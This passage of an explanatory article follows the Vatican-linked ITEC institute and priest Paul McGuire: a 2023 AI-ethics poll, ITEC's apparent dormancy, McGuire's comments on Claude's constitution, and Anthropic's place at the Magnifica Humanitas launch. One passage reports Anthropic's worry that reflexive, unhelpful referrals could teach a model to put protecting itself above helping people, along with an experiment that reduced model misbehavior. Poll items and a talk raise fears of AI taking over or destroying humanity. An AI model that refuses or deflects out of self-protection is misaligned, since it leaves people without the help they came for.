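The clearest outside notice came from the trade publication TechTarget, which listed the handbook among its top resources for building an ethical AI framework. In *12 top Resources to Build an Ethical AI Framework*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quoted TechTarget's description of the approach as "akin to DevSecOps for ethics". DevSecOps is the practice of checking software for security flaws throughout development instead of at the end, when they cost more to fix. The comparison fairly describes what the handbook's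 authors intended, but TechTarget only recommended the handbook as reading and did not report on a company that had tried the approach.

Tighe had described the handbook as a work in progress that the authors would update and expand as companies applied it and reported back. More than three years later, ITEC still offered the 2023 handbook on its page, with no mention of a second edition.

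## What ITEC and McGuire have done since 2023

ITEC's next publication after the handbook was an opinion poll. On November 7, 2023, ITEC and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics surveyed 3,000 American adults through Pollfish, an online polling service. The results, which have a margin of error of two percentage points, are in the center's *Ethics in the Age of AI*, which it announced that December.

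| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether they care about the ethics of AI | 82% yes |
| AI having a negative impact on the human race | 22% very concerned, 46% somewhat concerned |
| Regulating the companies that develop AI | 86% in favor |
| Clearer federal regulations on AI | 83% in favor |
| Whether those companies consider ethics when they design AI | 45% yes, 55% no |
| Trust in those companies | 49% completely or somewhat, 51% not really or not at all |
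| A temporary stop to consider AI's impact on society | 70% in favor |
| AI's overall effect on society | 55% help, 45% harm |
| Whether AI might take over the world and destroy humanity | 32% yes |

The 70% support for a temporary stop is hard to interpret because the question included a benefit of stopping but no drawback, and 45% of the respondents had never used a tool like ChatGPT. The center reported the last result under a heading that one in three people believe AI "will take over the world", but it had only asked whether AI might. A margin of error accounts for random sampling error but doesn't cover any differences between people who answer online polls and the rest of the country.

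The answers on regulation are more awkward for ITEC, which had just urged companies to act without waiting for the law. About six in seven respondents wanted legal regulation, and most doubted that companies were thinking about ethics at all. The center replied that many companies have people working on ethics, and cited case studies of IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. It suggested that the public might not know about this work, or might not think it common or effective. The survey had no questions that would distinguish between these explanations.

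### Whether ITEC is still a working institute

The survey is the newest publication on ITEC's web page. As of October 2026, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics listed no ITEC events there and no staff who work only for ITEC. The page still lists the center's experience as "37 years", which was correct in 2023. The two contacts are the center's press officer and Ann Skeet, now "interim executive director", presumably of the center as a whole, since Heider held the permanent title there. The news items on the page are an article that Brian Green co-wrote for Religion News Service and two press reports that quote him. In the university's online archive, the center has one ITEC collection, titled "Analogues or Outside Frameworks".

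McGuire himself has described little more than this. In *Pope Francis and the Ethics of AI*, which he wrote for The Valley Catholic after Francis died in April 2025, he said ITEC's mission was to foster "ethical leadership and responsible innovation" and mentioned no ITEC product other than the handbook. His biography at AI and Faith, which he joined as an adviser in August 2026, describes the handbook as "now in active use across the technology industry" but doesn't name any company using it.

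ITEC has been much less active than the people behind it, and it now looks mainly like a name for the Markkula Center's collaboration with the Vatican. It could be holding unannounced private meetings, since its founders have always liked working that way. But a working institute would normally have a program, a staff or some work from after 2023 to show its donors.

### Two days with the AI companies

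Their most important contact has been Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Gervasini (2026) reported in *Magnifica Humanitas seen deepening Church-tech ties, former Silicon Valley exec says* that Anthropic approached the Vatican for ethical guidance in 2024. McGuire seems to have become involved later. He told Observer that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, got in touch and wanted "direct help from the Vatican to convene" the industry. In the Vatican News interview that Nhip Cau Tam Giao reprinted, McGuire said he met Olah in autumn 2025 and now considers him "a dear friend".

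This resembles earlier accounts of worried technologists turning to the Church, but the evidence for those comes largely from churchmen. Here, Anthropic itself also says in *Claude’s new constitution* that it sought feedback from outside experts, and it lists theology among the fields it expects to consult again.

McGuire, Tighe and Green also took part in a two-day session with AI companies. McGuire described it to Crux in May 2026 but did not say when it took place. They spent the first day with Anthropic and the second with several other companies, including OpenAI and the people behind Google's Gemini. "It's not as broad as I would like it," McGuire said, but he thought it was a great place to start.

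One company had a day to itself, and its competitors shared the other. McGuire told Gervasini that the talks had become monthly over the previous year and were "mostly with Anthropic". This focus on one company differs from ITEC's original plan to use the Vatican's neutrality to bring competitors together, though it may only mean that Anthropic was keener than the rest.

### The credit in Claude's constitution

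Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026. The document runs to about 23,000 words and sets out the values and behavior the company wants from the model. Anthropic uses it in training, where Claude generates practice conversations and ranks possible answers according to the text. A comment that changed the wording could therefore, in principle, change how the model behaves.

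Press accounts differ on what McGuire, Tighe and Green contributed to Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, wrote that they were among the outsiders who "helped review" it, and was intrigued to find two Catholic clergymen on the list. Mares wrote that Anthropic invited McGuire and other faith leaders to advise on creating an ethical framework. Gervasini and AI and Faith both say McGuire helped "shape" the constitution. Observer also used "shape" for McGuire but said that Tighe and Green "reviewed" the text, which may imply that he did more.

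Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists on its last page, in alphabetical order, 16 "external commenters who gave detailed feedback or discussion", including Green, McGuire and Tighe along with law professors, philosophers and AI safety researchers. The list gives no affiliations and does not mention ITEC. AI and Faith's biography also treats the constitution as separate from ITEC's work, so the credit belongs to the three men personally rather than to ITEC.

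According to the same acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and helped gather outside comments. Several Claude models supplied first drafts of some passages. Askell and her colleagues would presumably have said so if a priest had also drafted passages. Their wording supports saying that McGuire "commented in detail" and perhaps that he "advised". He may also have "shaped" the text, but nobody has published evidence that Anthropic changed something because of what he said.

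The dates also limit how much McGuire could have changed. Willison recounts that late in 2025 a user got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. So Anthropic had already trained a finished model on a version of the text at about the time McGuire says he met Olah. AI and Faith dates the three men's work to both 2024 and 2025, which would have given him more time to influence the text, though that could refer to Tighe's earlier contacts.

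McGuire told Observer that he had advised Anthropic on making the model "more discerning". He does not think AI has a soul, but he compares its training, through repeated correction and exposure to good and bad behavior, to the way people form a conscience. The published text does lean in that direction. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they compare Claude to an experienced professional whom people trust to work without "rigid checklists". (McGuire had praised the ITEC handbook for being a checklist.)

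But Anthropic has a technical reason for the same preference. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their emotions, even when that doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. It could then act that way in unrelated situations. Engineers could have reached this view without moral theology, and perhaps they did.

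Anthropic has since widened its consultations to scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company says it is not trying to align Claude with any one tradition. It also describes an experiment that grew out of conversations with scholars of neuroscience and character formation about how a mentor can help someone resist pressure to act badly. Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. When researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, the model misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests.

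Anthropic gave no figures and did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The experiment is still more concrete than anything Tighe could point to in 2021, when he doubted that the Vatican's conversations had led to direct action. But nothing connects the experiment to him or to McGuire.

### What McGuire argued in 2026

In 2023 McGuire wanted companies to improve themselves before regulators acted. By May 2026 he was putting more emphasis on outsiders being able to see what companies do. "Transparency leads to accountability, and accountability leads to trust," he told Mares. If people do not know how companies develop these systems or what the systems are doing, he asked, "how could we regulate them?"

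Accountability does require transparency, since nobody can hold a company to account for something they can't see. But it also requires someone with the power to act on what they find. For example, publishing Claude's constitution lets outsiders tell which of Claude's behaviors Anthropic intended, as the company points out. That is useful, but Anthropic can still rewrite the document whenever it likes. Openness also doesn't always produce trust, because seeing inside an AI company might give people good reason to trust it less.

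McGuire expected investors to demand returns on the trillions of dollars going into AI, and he said that "capitalism needs human guidance". He admired the call for a "disarmament of the algorithms" in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He took the phrase to mean slowing the race to build ever more powerful systems, which he compared to the nuclear arms race. Yet he told Crux that he believed the industry would give up some of its profits to slow down and get the technology right. Olah was less reassuring at the encyclical's launch, where he said that commercial, geopolitical and personal ambitions put pressure on every major AI lab, however good its intentions.

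McGuire's urgency comes largely from his view that AI is "still malleable". He told Gervasini that people in the industry reject the idea that the pope spoke too late, though he thought "the window is closing". He wanted every religious tradition to take part. He next planned a series of "wisdom circles", where people from the Church and the industry would listen to one another, and he hoped a delegation would travel to Silicon Valley.

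He sounded more alarmed that autumn than he had in May, when he placed himself between those who think AI will destroy humanity and those who think it will save it. *Vatican tech advisor tells LA priests to engage with AI carefully* (Cisneros, 2026) reports on his September 28 talk at the annual gathering of priests of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles. He explained how AI models work and how priests might use them in ministry, then turned to the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity, saying, "All of humanity is on the line."

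McGuire argued that technology workers had recently been raising the alarm in public, and that priests could not ignore them because the behavior emerging in these systems "is frightening them". He has reasoned this way since his friends first came to him around 2013. Relying on people inside the companies is a reasonable way for a priest to judge a technical question, because they see systems that the public does not. But their fear doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, and frightened insiders disagree about that. He asked the priests only to study the subject and not "stand on the sidelines".

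### The invitation to Anthropic

On May 25, 2026, Olah sat three seats from Pope Leo at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* in the Vatican's synod hall. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, said the Vatican rarely invites such business executives. Leo was also the first pope to attend the presentation of an encyclical, according to Crux, and Anthropic was the only AI company with a place on the platform.

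Critics said this amounted to giving Anthropic an award and a chance to raise its profile. The timing helps their case, since the company filed to go public a week later. A Vatican official, speaking anonymously to reporters, replied that there had been one place and "you can't invite everyone". He added that "you have to dialogue with one". That remark is odd, because the Vatican's own people had been meeting OpenAI and Google.

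McGuire rejected the charge that Anthropic was using the Vatican to clean up its reputation. He also defended dialogue, recalling that during the conflict in Northern Ireland, people treated anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy too. He thought they were wrong. The technology companies "are building our future with or without us", he said, and the greatest risk was to do nothing. This is a good defense of talking to Anthropic, but the critics objected to giving the company a platform, and the Vatican could have kept up its monthly meetings without offering anyone a seat near the pope.

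His second reply, that Anthropic had earned the place by how it "regards safety", does answer them. His evidence was interpretability, research that tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model. He said there were probably only a hundred interpretability engineers in the world and that 60 of them worked at Anthropic, more than at all other companies combined.

McGuire gave no source for those numbers, so they are best treated as his estimate. He may have been repeating what he had heard from his friend Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher. The numbers also depend heavily on who is counted, since including researchers at universities and nonprofits would raise the total and lower Anthropic's share. A large team shows that a company is working on interpretability, but it doesn't show that the company has solved the problem.

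Crux also reported him as saying that Anthropic had vowed to give away 80% of its wealth. The company's co-founders actually made that pledge, and it covers their own wealth.

McGuire is also close to Anthropic, the company he was defending. He had advised on the constitution, befriended Olah, and was writing a novel with Claude's help. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, he published an opinion piece that National Catholic Reporter lists as *By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic holds moral line on AI*. Green joined other Catholic scholars in a court brief supporting the company. They may well have been right about that dispute. But Olah told the audience in Rome that the labs need "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", and McGuire has mostly praised Anthropic in public.

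The Vatican seems to have kept more distance from Anthropic, giving it a prominent place at the encyclical's launch but apparently no say over the text. *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Olah saw an advance copy and proposed withdrawing from the launch because of the encyclical's position on machine consciousness. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) also reported that he had considered pulling out. According to Hale, the pope did not give way, and Olah came anyway. In his speech, Olah said that researchers had found internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror" joy and fear, and that he did not know what this meant.
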